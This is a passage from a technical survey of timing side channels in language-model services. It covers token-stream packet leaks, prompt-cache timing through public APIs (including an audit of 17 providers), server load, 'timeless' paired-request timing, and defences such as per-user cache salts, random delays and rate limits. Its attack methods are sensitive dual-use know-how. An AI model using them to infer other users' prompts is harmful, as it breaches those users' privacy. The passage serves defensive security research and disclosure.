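The 230-fold increase overstates the extra traffic because Wei and colleagues counted only the text, about 4.5 bytes per packet. If each packet also carries 150 bytes of formatting, as on Claude 3, its size grows less than eightfold. Grouping tokens adds no data but makes the user wait. When Wei and colleagues grouped the tokens from 20 rounds, the accuracy of one attack fell from 65% to 9.2%. If each round took 40 milliseconds, the user would see new text every 0.8 seconds.

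Sending one packet at a fixed interval is the only defence in the table designed to hide the timing completely. If no token is ready, the server sends an empty packet, and if several are ready, the extra ones wait. The packets must all be the same size, or the observer could pick out the empty ones. The length of the answer remains visible unless the server keeps sending packets after the answer ends.

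A provider's padding or grouping protects only its own connection. Many chatbots get their answers from another company's API and stream them to their own users. When Zhang and colleagues built such a chatbot on GPT-4o with Next.js, a common web framework, it forwarded the grouped tokens one by one. An observer near the user could identify the medical topic 92.0% of the time, compared with 73.0% on OpenAI's own connection.

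Delaying only the start of an answer doesn't help either. If the server holds back the first token while the model keeps generating, several tokens are ready by the time it starts sending. *Mirage* (2026), a defence for prompt caches, instead delays the whole stream by the same amount. This hides a fast start, which would suggest that the service had already processed the prompt, but leaves the gaps between later tokens unchanged. An observer could still use those gaps to infer what the answer is about.

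## Prompt caches timed through public APIs

The wait before an answer begins can reveal whether a service has recently processed another prompt that starts the same way. If the service shares stored results between customers, as seven commercial providers did in 2024, anyone who can query it can use this delay to learn what other customers have sent.

### What a prompt cache stores

A language model handles a request in two stages. The first, called prefill, processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer. The second generates the remaining tokens. During prefill, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to find the relevant earlier tokens and the values to take information from them.

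In nearly all chat models, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts with the same first 2,000 tokens therefore have the same keys and values for those tokens. A service with a prompt cache keeps this data after a request ends. When a new prompt begins the same way (a hit), the model processes only what follows the shared beginning. If the first word is different, the model can't use the stored data for the new prompt, even if the rest is identical.

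A cache hit shortens the time to first token, which is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer. This delay also includes network travel and any wait in the server's queue, which a hit on the observer's own prompt doesn't change.

### How much time a hit saves

*Mirage* models the time to first token on a cache miss as a + bL, where L is the number of tokens in the prompt, a is a fixed overhead and b is the processing time per token. A hit on h tokens then saves about b × h, so longer shared text saves more time.

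The size of b depends on the model and the GPU. Processing one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 trillion operations for 1,024 tokens. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, measured a saving of 68 milliseconds for a hit of this length on an Nvidia L40S GPU, which implies about 240 trillion operations per second. For 4,096 tokens, the saving was about 300 milliseconds. This is slightly more than four times as long, probably because the model also compares each token with all the earlier ones, and this work grows with the square of the length.

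The service also has to fetch the stored keys and values. For Llama 3.1 8B, the model in this test, they take up 128 KB per token, or about 0.54 GB for 4,096 tokens. The table shows the estimated time saved if the server copies them at 25 GB per second from main memory or 5 GB per second from a fast disk, and finishes copying before it starts computing.

| Where the data is | Time to fetch it | Saving on the L40S | Saving on a GPU three times as fast |
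|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | almost none | 300 ms | 100 ms |
| Main memory | 21 ms | 279 ms | 79 ms |
| Disk | 107 ms | 193 ms | none (7 ms slower) |

A faster GPU shrinks the gap because it recomputes the prompt sooner, while copying the cached data takes as long as before. If that data is on disk, the gap can disappear.

The share of waiting time that a cache hit saves varies widely. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) found that cached prompts took 22% as long as new ones on Nvidia A100 hardware. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* gives a reduction of up to 80%. In tests of long agent tasks through public APIs, *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) reports average reductions of 30.9% for GPT-4o, 22.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

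### An audit of 17 providers

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested which services cached prompts and who shared the cache. They ran the tests from California in September and early October 2024 and controlled both the sender's and the observer's accounts.

Each prompt consisted of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, so each letter was one token. To time a miss, the researchers sent a new random prompt. To time an expected hit, they first sent a random prompt from one account, up to 25 times, to get it into the cache. Then, from the second account, they sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending. They asked for only one token of output, so the response time was the time to first token. They collected 250 response times of each kind, in random order to guard against drift.

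They compared the two sets with a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every possible time t, the test subtracts the share of misses faster than t from the share of expected hits faster than t. The largest difference, D, is the test statistic. If 60% of the expected hits but only 20% of the misses took less than 100 milliseconds, D would be at least 0.4. The test doesn't require the noise to be normally distributed, and it can detect caching even if only some of the expected hits are actual cache hits.

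If the service doesn't cache prompts, both sets come from the same distribution, and the p-value is the probability of a D at least this large by chance. Gu and colleagues required a p-value below 10⁻⁸, and a lower one when they ran several tests on the same service. With 250 timings in each set, a p-value of 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a D of about 0.27.

The researchers found caching at eight of the 17 providers. They then repeated the test with two accounts in the same organisation (a group of users with shared billing) and with two unrelated accounts. Seven providers shared a cache among all their customers. The table shows the widest sharing for each model and how many times the researchers had to send a prompt to detect it. Average precision, the score used in the Whisper Leak test, is based here on a single response time, and guessing gives about 0.5. Some services reported their own processing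 time with each answer, so the researchers could also calculate average precision with network delay excluded.

| Provider and model | Cache shared by | Times sent | Precision, observer's clock | Precision, server's clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicate, Llama 3 8B | everyone | 1 | – | 1.00 |
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | everyone | 1 | 0.90 | – |
| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | everyone | 1 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
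| Deep Infra, Llama 3.1 8B | everyone | 5 | 0.84 | – |
| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | everyone | 5 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Azure, text-embedding-3-small | everyone | 25 | 0.80 | – |
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | everyone | 25 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | one organisation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | one organisation | 1 | 0.84 | – |

On Replicate, every expected hit was faster than every miss, so the p-value was 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰, the smallest this test can give with 250 timings in each set. The results for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku matched the providers' documentation, which stated that members of an organisation share a cache.

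The audit also revealed an undisclosed part of the design of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a model that turns text into a list of numbers. In some embedding models, every token depends on the tokens after it as well as those before, so the model can't reuse stored data when the end of the text changes. OpenAI's model did reuse stored data, so it must be built like a chat model, with no token depending on later ones.

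Gu and colleagues told the providers about their findings in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. To their knowledge, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model.

### Why internet jitter doesn't hide the gap

The researchers published server-side times for text-embedding-3-small. In each of two series, they sent one prompt 25 times in a row. Of the 50 requests, 13 were cache hits, with a median time of 35 milliseconds, and 37 were misses, with a median of 94 milliseconds. The slowest hit took 63 milliseconds and the fastest miss 76, so the two groups did not overlap. The hits also returned slightly different numbers from most of the misses, which is separate evidence that the model had reused stored data.

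The gap of 59 milliseconds is about 118 million cycles at 2 GHz. Suppose the jitter has a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, far more than on the single-hop connection that Kalyanapu and colleagues measured. An observer who knows both means would misjudge about 0.2% of single measurements. If the two cases differed by only 200 cycles, the same jitter would raise the number of measurements needed for a 1% error rate to about 216 billion, which would take 68 years at a hundred requests a second.

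A large gap matters even more here because the observer can't reliably repeat a measurement. Their own request puts the prompt into the cache, so if they send it again, a fast answer may only reflect their first request. For a 1% error rate with one measurement, the gap must be at least 4.65 times the standard deviation of the noise. A gap of 59 milliseconds therefore allows a standard deviation of up to about 13 milliseconds. The audit could use 250 measurements because the researchers put a new prompt into the cache for each one.

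The table of providers also suggests that the network was a minor source of error. Average precision on the observer's clock was within 0.02 of that on the server's clock for three of the four models with both figures, and 0.07 lower for GPT-4o mini. Many of the errors probably came from requests that were expected to hit the cache but missed. If half of the expected hits had been real and faster than every miss, and the other half had looked just like misses, average precision would have been 0.82, close to most of the results.

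Short matches leak much less. On the three services tested, precision was fairly stable for prompts of more than about 1,000 tokens and fell to chance as the prompts became shorter. The researchers also could not reliably detect one additional cached token, which an attacker would need to do to reconstruct an unknown prompt token by token. On the L40S, one cached token saves only about 0.07 milliseconds, and software that stores tokens in blocks may save no time until a whole block matches.

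### Misleading times

A large service runs many machines, and a prompt in one machine's cache doesn't speed up a request that goes to another. This probably explains why the researchers had to send prompts to text-embedding-3-small 25 times. OpenAI now tries to send prompts with the same beginning to the same machine, but traffic above 15 requests a minute can overflow to other machines. An observer who sends requests quickly may therefore cause misses unrelated to other customers' activity. Rate limits can have a similar effect, because client software that waits and retries after a refusal may add the wait to the measured time.

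The opposite error can occur when answers are fast for reasons other than caching. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested Groq, Fireworks and OpenAI in November and December 2025, with 250 pairs of misses and expected hits in each setting. Some services report how many tokens came from the cache, so Fahey could compare the times with these counts. The table shows three results where the times alone would have been misleading.

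| Setting | Mean time, misses | Mean time, expected hits | Tokens reported from the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq, same account | 460 ms | 766 ms | yes |
| Groq, different accounts | 432 ms | 292 ms | no |
| OpenAI through a gateway, different accounts with their own keys | 1,580 ms | 1,270 ms | no |

The p-value in the second row was 0.008. A researcher using the common threshold of 0.05 would have reported that Groq shared its cache between accounts, but Fahey used the same threshold of 10⁻⁸ as Gu and colleagues.

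A real cache hit can also be undetectable from timing. DeepSeek's service reported hits during the 2024 audit, but the researchers found no significant timing difference, even with a two-sided test. DeepSeek had said its cache stores data on disk, so slow retrieval may explain the result. OpenAI likewise warns that a request billed at the reduced price for cached tokens may not reuse stored data or get a faster answer.

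### Open-source servers under realistic traffic

Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, ran the vLLM serving software themselves, which let them vary conditions one at a time. The time gap between cache hits and misses grew with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, and was negligible for a model with 0.5 billion parameters. It was smaller on an Nvidia H100 than on the older A100 because the H100 processed misses faster. As requests per second rose, hit and miss times became nearly indistinguishable on both GPUs because waiting and batching took up most of the time.

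*Mirage* also shows a strong effect of model size. Its tests included a published attack that tries to identify the next token of a secret from 467 candidates. With one request at a time and no defence, the attack succeeded for 6.2% of targets on a model with 1.8 billion parameters, 33.4% on one with 8 billion and 92.4% on one with 14 billion. But Gu and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size on Fireworks' service. A provider can run a larger model on more or faster GPUs, which would offset the extra computation.

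Sun and Xiao replayed recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud on a vLLM server with one L40S GPU. They measured an observer's advantage, the share of cached texts that the observer identifies as cached minus the share of uncached texts that the observer mistakes for cached. Guessing gives 0 and perfect detection gives 1. With the server at a quarter to half of its capacity, an observer using the time to first token had an advantage of at most 0.19 for 1,024-token texts. In one run, the median times for hits and misses differed by 1 to 16 milliseconds, while the standard deviation was 43 to 91 milliseconds. For 4,096-token texts, the advantage was still 0.79 to 0.97.

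A cache hit shortens the observer's own request and also lets every request queued behind it finish earlier, because the server skips part of the prompt and starts on the next request sooner. Server load hides the second effect less well than the first. On an otherwise idle server, a 1,024-token hit made each of 16 waiting requests finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An observer who also had requests in the queue could detect cached texts of 256 tokens or more with an advantage of at least 0.98, at loads up to half the server's capacity.

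At three-quarters of capacity, this advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, mainly because the server had run out of memory and deleted the stored data before the observer's request arrived. Sending requests to several servers in turn also reduced it, to 0.45 on two servers and at most 0.11 on four for a 1,024-token text. This rotation also makes the cache less useful to honest customers, because their requests more often reach a server without the stored data.

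### Separate caches and delayed answers

The most direct defence is a separate cache for each user or organisation. In vLLM, an operator can separate the caches by adding a secret value, called a salt, to the label under which the server stores each block of tokens. Customers with different salts never share cached blocks, even if their prompts are identical.

Separate caches create more extra work for the server when different users' prompts have more text in common. Gu and colleagues expect little extra work, because different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) also points out that each user can still reuse their own earlier text, as in a long conversation. But many users of one application may send the same long instructions, which the server then has to process again for each user.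 In one of the workloads that Pennas and colleagues tested, text was repeated only between different users, so separate caches produced no hits.

Other defences keep a single cache and try to hide cache hits. The table lists overheads measured on different models and workloads, so they are not directly comparable.

| Defence | Measured by | Cost | What still leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cache per user | *Mirage* | median time to first token 44% to 46% longer on a 14-billion-parameter model | nothing about other users' prompts through the cache |
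| Delay all sensitive requests until a miss would have finished | *Mirage* | median rises from about 150 to 417 ms | the saving for requests further back in the queue |
| Delay only once a second, different guess follows soon after the first | *Mirage* | 150 ms normally, 418 ms during an attack | the first guess |
| Restrict reuse after a second user's first hit | Pennas and colleagues | average time within 5% to 10% of full sharing | the first hit |
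| Random delay on every answer | Sun and Xiao | 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per answer on average | an advantage of 0.1 |

Separate caches also reduce the number of requests a server can handle. In the *Mirage* tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, a server with separate caches reached its limit at about 14 requests per second, while one with a shared cache handled about 1.6 times as many.

Delaying hits keeps this capacity, because the GPU works on other requests while the finished answer waits. But those other requests then finish earlier, which is the leak that Sun and Xiao measured. When they hid everything about the hit itself and left the schedule unchanged, the observer's advantage stayed between 0.96 and 0.99. They did not test *Mirage*, but it should have the same leak when other requests in the queue leave without a delay. *Mirage* did reduce the success rate of three published attacks,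 all of which need many guesses, to at most 0.4%.

Restricting reuse after the first hit also leaks information. The server marks a block of text once a second user has reused it, and the mark changes how much later users can reuse. Sun and Xiao could detect these marks with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98. Adding random delays with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, as Addagada had proposed, still left the advantage above 0.98 when the observer combined the times of several requests.

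Sun and Xiao also proved that if customers get faster answers because of text that others have sent, the speed carries information about that text. A defence that leaks nothing can therefore reduce the provider's computation but can't make answers faster for customers. Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for each group of users who trust one another. Addagada suggests applying the salt only from the point where prompts start to differ, and estimates from a simulation that this keeps 93% of the benefit, though an observer could still find out whether someone had recently used the shared part.

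### Where services draw the boundary

The large providers now separate their customers' caches, but at different levels. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101*, only members of the same organisation share a cache. Pennas and colleagues report that Anthropic has narrowed sharing from the organisation to the workspace, a subdivision of an organisation. They also report that Amazon Bedrock separates caches by account and Google's Vertex AI by project. According to Microsoft's *prompt caching* documentation, Azure subscriptions do not share caches. vLLM still shares its cache among all users by default. Its developers added the optional salt after a vulnerability, CVE-2025-46570, was disclosed.

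These boundaries don't protect an application's users from one another if the application sends all their prompts through one account. Fahey found this at OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers. He found no cache sharing between accounts when he used Groq, Fireworks and OpenAI directly, but he found it at all three when he went through OpenRouter's own accounts. On Fireworks, expected hits were 42 milliseconds faster on average, with a p-value of 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Groq reported cached tokens for every request, and OpenAI for 4.8% of them. The sharing disappeared when each user supplied their own provider key. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but Fahey heard nothing further.

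An observer can detect cache hits without timing when the service reports the number of cached tokens or charges less for them. OpenAI's documentation now warns application developers about "cache-hit probing", in which one user submits guesses to learn what another has sent. It recommends a separate cache key for each customer, which keeps both cache reuse and billing separate. On its newer models, OpenAI keeps cached text for at least 30 minutes, or 12 hours if the developer pays more, so without separate keys an observer has at least that long to test a guess.

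## Server load and network jitter in remote measurement

Response times vary for a remote observer partly because network delay varies and partly because other users' requests keep the server busy. Network delay doesn't depend on what the server computes, so it adds noise without changing the timing gap between requests. Server load adds noise too, but it can also change the gap, because a longer request may spend more time competing with others. Some methods cancel network delay but not the delay from server load.

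*Queuing for Secrets* by Bozzolan and colleagues deals mainly with the time requests spend waiting in a queue. Its results come from websites, so they apply to machine learning models only by analogy.

### How a busy server stretches response times

The study models a server as a single processor that divides its capacity equally among all current requests, an arrangement called processor sharing. With three requests, each runs at a third of full speed. Real web servers come close to this by switching rapidly between requests. The load factor ρ is the rate at which requests arrive divided by the rate at which the server can complete them. A server that can complete 40 requests a second and receives 16 has a load factor of 0.4.

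In this model, a request with service time z has an expected response time of

E[R] = z / (1 − ρ)

At a load factor of 0.4, every request takes on average 1.67 times as long as it would alone, and at 0.7 it takes 3.33 times as long. The timing gap between two requests grows by the same factor, but the spread of the response times grows faster, which makes the gap harder for an observer to detect.

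The table compares a 20-millisecond request with a 30-millisecond one on a server whose other requests take 25 milliseconds on average. The standard deviations follow from the waiting-time distribution that Coffman, Muntz and Trotter derived in 1970, which Bozzolan and colleagues also build on. The last column uses the error formula for two known means.

| Load factor | Mean response times | Timing gap | Standard deviations | Measurements for 1% error |
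|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 and 30 ms | 10 ms | none | 1 |
| 0.4 | 33.3 and 50 ms | 16.7 ms | 19.5 and 28.2 ms | 45 |
| 0.7 | 66.7 and 100 ms | 33.3 ms | 53.6 and 78.9 ms | 86 |

Between load factors of 0.4 and 0.7, the gap doubles but the standard deviations nearly triple, so the two distributions overlap more. Near full load, the gap and the spread grow at the same rate, and the number of measurements needed levels off at about 135. These measurements must be independent, but a backlog of requests affects every measurement until it clears. In this example, backlogs fade over about 0.2 seconds at a load factor of 0.4 and 0.9 seconds at 0.7, so the observer has to space requests further apart on a busier server.

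Checking whether any answer takes less than 30 milliseconds works better here than averaging. The 30-millisecond request can never finish that fast, but the 20-millisecond request takes exactly 20 milliseconds if it reaches an idle server and finishes before another request arrives. This happens 44% of the time at a load factor of 0.4 and 17% of the time at 0.7, so an observer needs at most 9 measurements at the lower load and 25 at the higher one.

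Load is a much bigger obstacle when the timing gap is small compared with the whole request. Waking Intel's matrix unit adds about 10 microseconds, and detecting that takes 49 measurements with the network noise that Kalyanapu and colleagues measured. If the request takes 25 milliseconds and the load factor is 0.4, waiting alone has a standard deviation of 24 milliseconds, and averaging takes about 45 million measurements. Using only the 40% of requests that met no competition would reduce this to about 120, but only if the server always took the same time for the same request. Real service times usually vary by far more than 10 microseconds.

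### Estimating the load of a website

Bozzolan and colleagues showed how load affects timing measurements, using their own installation of WordPress, a common website program. They compared requests from logged-in and logged-out users on a server that could complete 40 requests a second. At a load factor of 0.4, the distributions of the two mean response times overlapped considerably with 16 observations of each kind and were better separated with 100. At 0.7, they were virtually impossible to tell apart with 16 observations and still difficult with 100. The researchers present these results in plots, without error rates.

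Their method estimates the load instead of just collecting more timings. The observer times both kinds of request at different hours and treats the averages from the quietest period as the service times. Rearranging the formula then gives the current load:

ρ = 1 − (mean service time / mean response time)

If a request took 25 milliseconds in the quietest period and takes 50 now, the estimated load factor is 0.5. The server doesn't have to be completely idle in the quietest period. If the load factor during that period was 0.2, the observer overestimates the service times by 25% and underestimates the later load, but the two errors cancel in the predicted mean.

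The model uses the load and the service times to predict the distribution of response times for each kind of request. Bayes' theorem then uses new timings to calculate the probability that the request was of each kind. The program stops when either probability reaches 90%, or gives no answer if neither has reached it after 20 requests.

Network travel time would distort the load estimate. A round trip of 40 milliseconds would raise the 25 and 50 milliseconds in the example to 65 and 90, lowering the estimated load factor from 0.5 to 0.28. The researchers therefore subtract the shortest round trip of a request that needs almost no computation, such as one that only redirects the browser to another address. This removes the fixed part of the travel time but leaves the jitter, which the model then counts as waiting time.

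In an earlier version of the study, *Stochastic Models for Remote Timing Attacks* (2025), the method tolerated a good deal of jitter. The researchers added simulated network delays to timings from a local web application. With a standard deviation of 0.3 or 7 milliseconds, every prediction was correct. With 21 milliseconds of normally distributed jitter, the method gave no answer in 9% of cases and a wrong answer in some of the rest. Spreading the requests over two servers with different hardware and load raised the share of cases without an answer only slightly, from zero to 3%.

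In the same version, Bozzolan and colleagues compared their queueing method with Crosby and colleagues' low-percentile test. On one application, the low-percentile test was inconclusive in about 20% of cases at the lowest load and 50% at the highest, while the queueing method was correct every time.

The advantage was smaller on the public Internet. The 2026 study used the researchers' own accounts on 13 popular websites to test how well each method could detect whether a browser was logged in. One of the methods was BakingTimer, an earlier method that applies a t-test to the response times. Each method was tried 208 times.

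| | 2026 model | 2025 model | BakingTimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 132 | 113 | 95 |
| Wrong | 32 | 36 | 10 |
| No answer | 44 | 59 | 103 |
| Correct, as a share of answers given | 80% | 76% | 90% |
| Correct, if a coin toss replaces each missing answer | 74% | 69% | 70% |

The new model gave the most correct answers, which is the result the researchers emphasize, but BakingTimer was more reliable when it did answer. In the 59 cases where only the new model answered, it was right 63% of the time. In the last row, which compares the three methods on equal terms, modelling the load appears to gain only about four percentage points over BakingTimer.

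### Two requests in one packet

In 2020, Van Goethem and colleagues avoided network jitter by comparing the order of two answers instead of measuring time. In their "timeless" approach, the observer puts two requests into one network packet and knows the processing time of only one. The requests reach the server together, so any delay on the way affects them equally. The server works on both at the same time and sends each answer when it is ready. Its packets carry sequence numbers, so the observer can tell which answer left first even if delays on the way back differ.

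The slower request finishes last if its extra processing time exceeds the remaining timing differences between the two requests. Those differences come from random variation in the server's processing and from the small head start one request gets because the server decrypts them one after the other. The researchers had to compensate for the head start.

They tested the approach on cloud servers running nginx, a widely used web server program, which just paused for a set time before answering. The table shows how many measurements they needed for 95% accuracy. A dash means even 100,000 were not enough.

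| Timing gap | Timeless, over the Internet (pairs) | Ordinary timing, within Europe | Ordinary timing, on the server itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ns | 39,342 | – | – |
| 200 ns | 9,917 | – | 17,533 |
| 1 µs | 466 | – | 856 |
| 10 µs | 11 | 23,220 | 20 |
| 50 µs | 6 | 333 | 14 |

Over the Internet, the timeless approach could detect gaps a hundred times smaller than ordinary timing could, and it did at least as well as ordinary timing on the server itself. Halving the gap from 200 to 100 nanoseconds quadrupled the number of pairs needed, as the sample-size formula predicts. Recording only the order within each pair loses some information, so with small gaps and normally distributed noise it takes about 57% more pairs than recording the exact time difference would. This is a small drawback compared with the benefit of removing the network jitter.

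A leak that seems hidden by jitter may therefore become usable later. The Daily Swig, a security news site, reports that HackerOne had left a timing leak in its search function unfixed after earlier reports because exploiting it seemed infeasible. With the timeless approach, fewer than 20 request pairs were enough to tell whether a search had found anything.

The approach works only if the requests arrive together, the server processes them at the same time, and the answers leave in the order in which they finish. HTTP/2, a common protocol for web traffic, allows this on a single connection, but the older HTTP/1.1 does not. Many websites also use a content delivery network, whose servers receive requests and usually forward them to the website's own server over HTTP/1.1, so jitter on that last stretch affects each request separately. The smallest detectable gap also depends on the server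 software. With the Apache web server, it was 500 nanoseconds, probably because Apache does more work per request and its processing time varies more.

Sending requests together cancels network noise but not all the noise from a busy server, because two requests that arrive at the same moment can still run on different processor cores and compete with different users' work. The tests did not include a controlled load from other users.

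*Time and Time Again* (Vanderlinden, Van Goethem and Vanhoef, 2026) tested a related method under background load. The method avoids network jitter by using the timestamps that a server writes into its own packets when it receives a request and when it answers. About 900 background requests a second made no noticeable difference to a test of whether a username existed on a file server. But the load factor also depends on how much processor time each request took. If each took 0.1 milliseconds, 900 a second would use only 9% of one core. The timing gap was also large enough to detect with a single login attempt, so the result is little evidence about small gaps on a busy server.

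### From web servers to model servers

How well these results apply to model inference depends on the kind of model. A server that runs an image classifier separately for each request works much like a web server. If several requests share its processor, the formula z/(1 − ρ) should be roughly right. A timeless measurement could then detect a 10-microsecond gap with a few dozen pairs. This is an inference from the web tests, not a measured result for a model.

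The web tests' requests took up only 100 to 150 bytes each, so two could fit in one packet, which holds about 1,460 bytes. A photograph doesn't fit in a packet, and neither do the 5,000-letter prompts from the caching audit, each of which would fill about seven. The observer would need another way to make two such requests arrive together. Running them at the same time could also destroy the leak, for example if they share a core and one warms up the matrix unit for the other.

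Language model servers fit the processor-sharing model less well. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, describe a typical server that processes prompts in steps. Each step takes a limited number of tokens from the waiting prompts, in order of arrival. The time to first token then consists of network travel, the rest of the step running when the request arrives, any steps before the request's turn, and the steps that process its prompt. Most of the waiting happens before the server starts on the prompt, so a short prompt waits about as long as a long one.

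Waiting of this kind adds noise without enlarging the timing gap. If the server in the earlier example handled requests one at a time, the gap between the 20- and 30-millisecond requests would stay at 10 milliseconds. An observer who averages would need about 240 measurements instead of 45 at a load factor of 0.4, and 1,370 instead of 86 at 0.7. Crosby and colleagues' assumption that load only adds jitter therefore fits language models better than websites. It also fits the earlier test with recorded Azure traffic, in which queueing largely hid the time saved by a 1,024-token cache hit.

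Processing prompts in steps would also weaken a timeless measurement. Two prompts that finish in the same step produce their first tokens together, so the order of the answers is weak evidence of which needed less computation. If the service sends the prompts to different machines, the order may only reflect which machine had the shorter queue. Caching can also affect which machine handles a prompt, because services often send a prompt to a machine that already stores its beginning. In Sun and Xiao's tests with eight machines, 78% of the reused tokens belonged to requests that would otherwise have gone to another machine.

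A single load factor can't describe such a server either. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) found that when some users request very long answers, other users' time to first token often hardly changes, even if the long requests make up a large share of the work. An attack that strained the GPU's memory slowed first tokens far more. An observer who estimates load from the number of requests could therefore be badly wrong.

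An experiment by Sun and Xiao on the public APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shows that little of another user's work may be visible on a large service. In each trial, one program sent either a very long new prompt or a 64-token one, while others sent short prompts just before and after it. Sun and Xiao then tried to infer from the short prompts' response times whether the long prompt had been sent. The table gives upper limits, at 95% confidence, on the observer's advantage, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

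| Service | Long prompt | One short request | A burst of short requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 131,000 tokens | 0.019 | 0.051 |
| OpenAI | 98,000 tokens | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| Google | 98,000 tokens | 0.035 | 0.148 |

None of these limits exceeded what measurement noise alone could produce. The long prompt did create extra work, since its own response time revealed it with an advantage of at least 0.76. The service may have sent the short requests to other machines, or its scheduler may have kept the long prompt from delaying them. The test doesn't measure how much noise all other customers' combined traffic adds to response times.

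### How much a random delay helps

A server can add noise deliberately by holding each answer for a random time. If the delay is independent of the secret, it leaves the timing gap unchanged and adds its own variance to that of the existing noise. The sample-size formula becomes

n ≈ 4.65² × (σ² + s²) / Δ²

where s is the standard deviation of the added delay. Van Goethem and colleagues consider a delay chosen evenly between 0 and 3.46 milliseconds, which has a mean of 1.73 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 1 millisecond. For a gap of 10 microseconds and network noise of 15, this raises the number of measurements from 49 to about 217,000. At a hundred requests a second, the observer needs 36 minutes instead of half a second.

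Even this overstates the protection, because the delay has a fixed minimum, so the slower case can never produce an answer as fast as the fastest ones from the other case. Without network noise, about 1,600 measurements would give a 99% chance of seeing one of these very fast answers. Network noise raises this number by blurring the boundary between the two cases, but an observer who looks at the fastest answers can still do much better than one who averages.

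Hiding a large timing gap requires random delays that users would notice. A prompt cache hit saved 59 milliseconds on OpenAI's embedding model, and one measurement was usually enough to detect it. To cut an observer's accuracy on a single measurement to 60%, the added delay would have to be spread evenly between 0 and 295 milliseconds. This would delay answers by almost 150 milliseconds on average, which is more time than the cache saves.

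Van Goethem and colleagues propose random delays for the more limited purpose of restoring the noise that a timeless measurement cancels, so that the observer is no better off than with ordinary timing. Only requests that arrive together need the delay. In a simulation based on 237 million real web requests, 91% needed it. The share fell to 21% when the researchers excluded fixed content, such as images, and requests whose processing times were too different to confuse.

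### Constant time, fixed release times and rate limits

Constant-time execution removes the timing gap, so taking more measurements doesn't help the observer. It also works at any load, because two requests that need the same work wait in the same way. Making all the relevant code constant-time is difficult. Billy Bob Brumley (2026), in *SoK*, calls constant-time programming the primary defence for cryptographic software but finds that its meaning varies between researchers and companies. He also found a leak in how two major cryptographic libraries load private keys, a step outside the encryption algorithm. A model server also runs code outside the model, such as the database lookup in the FeatureBleed tests.

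The server can instead hold every answer until a fixed time after the request arrives, as Asher and colleagues proposed. With a 100-millisecond deadline, the 20- and 30-millisecond requests look the same on an idle server. At a load factor of 0.7, however, the slower request takes 100 milliseconds on average, so many answers are late. The slower request misses the deadline more often, so timing again helps an observer tell the two apart. A deadline long enough for busy periods makes everyone wait when the server is quiet. In Sun and Xiao's tests, fixed delays long enough to limit the observer's advantage to 0.10 added between 0.83 and about 2 seconds per request.

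A server can instead adjust the release time to its current load. *Mirage* continually updates its estimate of how long a cache miss takes and delays protected answers to match. Sun and Xiao predict, for each request, when the first token would have been ready without the hidden cache hit. On two machines at full load, their method kept 98% of the throughput of an unprotected cache and added at most a quarter of a second to the 90th-percentile time to first token. Both methods hide the time saved by the cache but can't make a busy server answer sooner.

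Waiting can itself leak information, because a user's own delays show how busy other users are. *Quantifying the Information Leakage in Timing Side Channels in Deterministic Work-Conserving Schedulers* (2014) describes this leak as inevitable when a server never sits idle while requests are waiting. Giving each user fixed time slots removes the leak but wastes capacity. With ten users and 25-millisecond slots, a request that just misses its slot waits 225 milliseconds, even if the other nine users are idle.

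A rate limit restricts how many measurements an observer can make, but it changes neither the gap nor the noise. It works well with random delays. At 1,000 requests a day, 217,000 measurements would take seven months, but an observer who uses the fastest answers needs only 1,600, which would take less than two days. A rate limit does not protect against a leak that a single measurement reveals.

An observer with many machines can also get around limits that apply to each network address. In another of Vanderlinden and colleagues' tests, the server blocked any address after five failed logins. The researchers spread 30 attempts over several machines and could still tell with 95% success whether a username existed. They could combine the results because their method doesn't depend on the network path, whereas ordinary response times from different places are hard to compare. A limit on each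 paying account is harder to avoid, since each extra account costs money.
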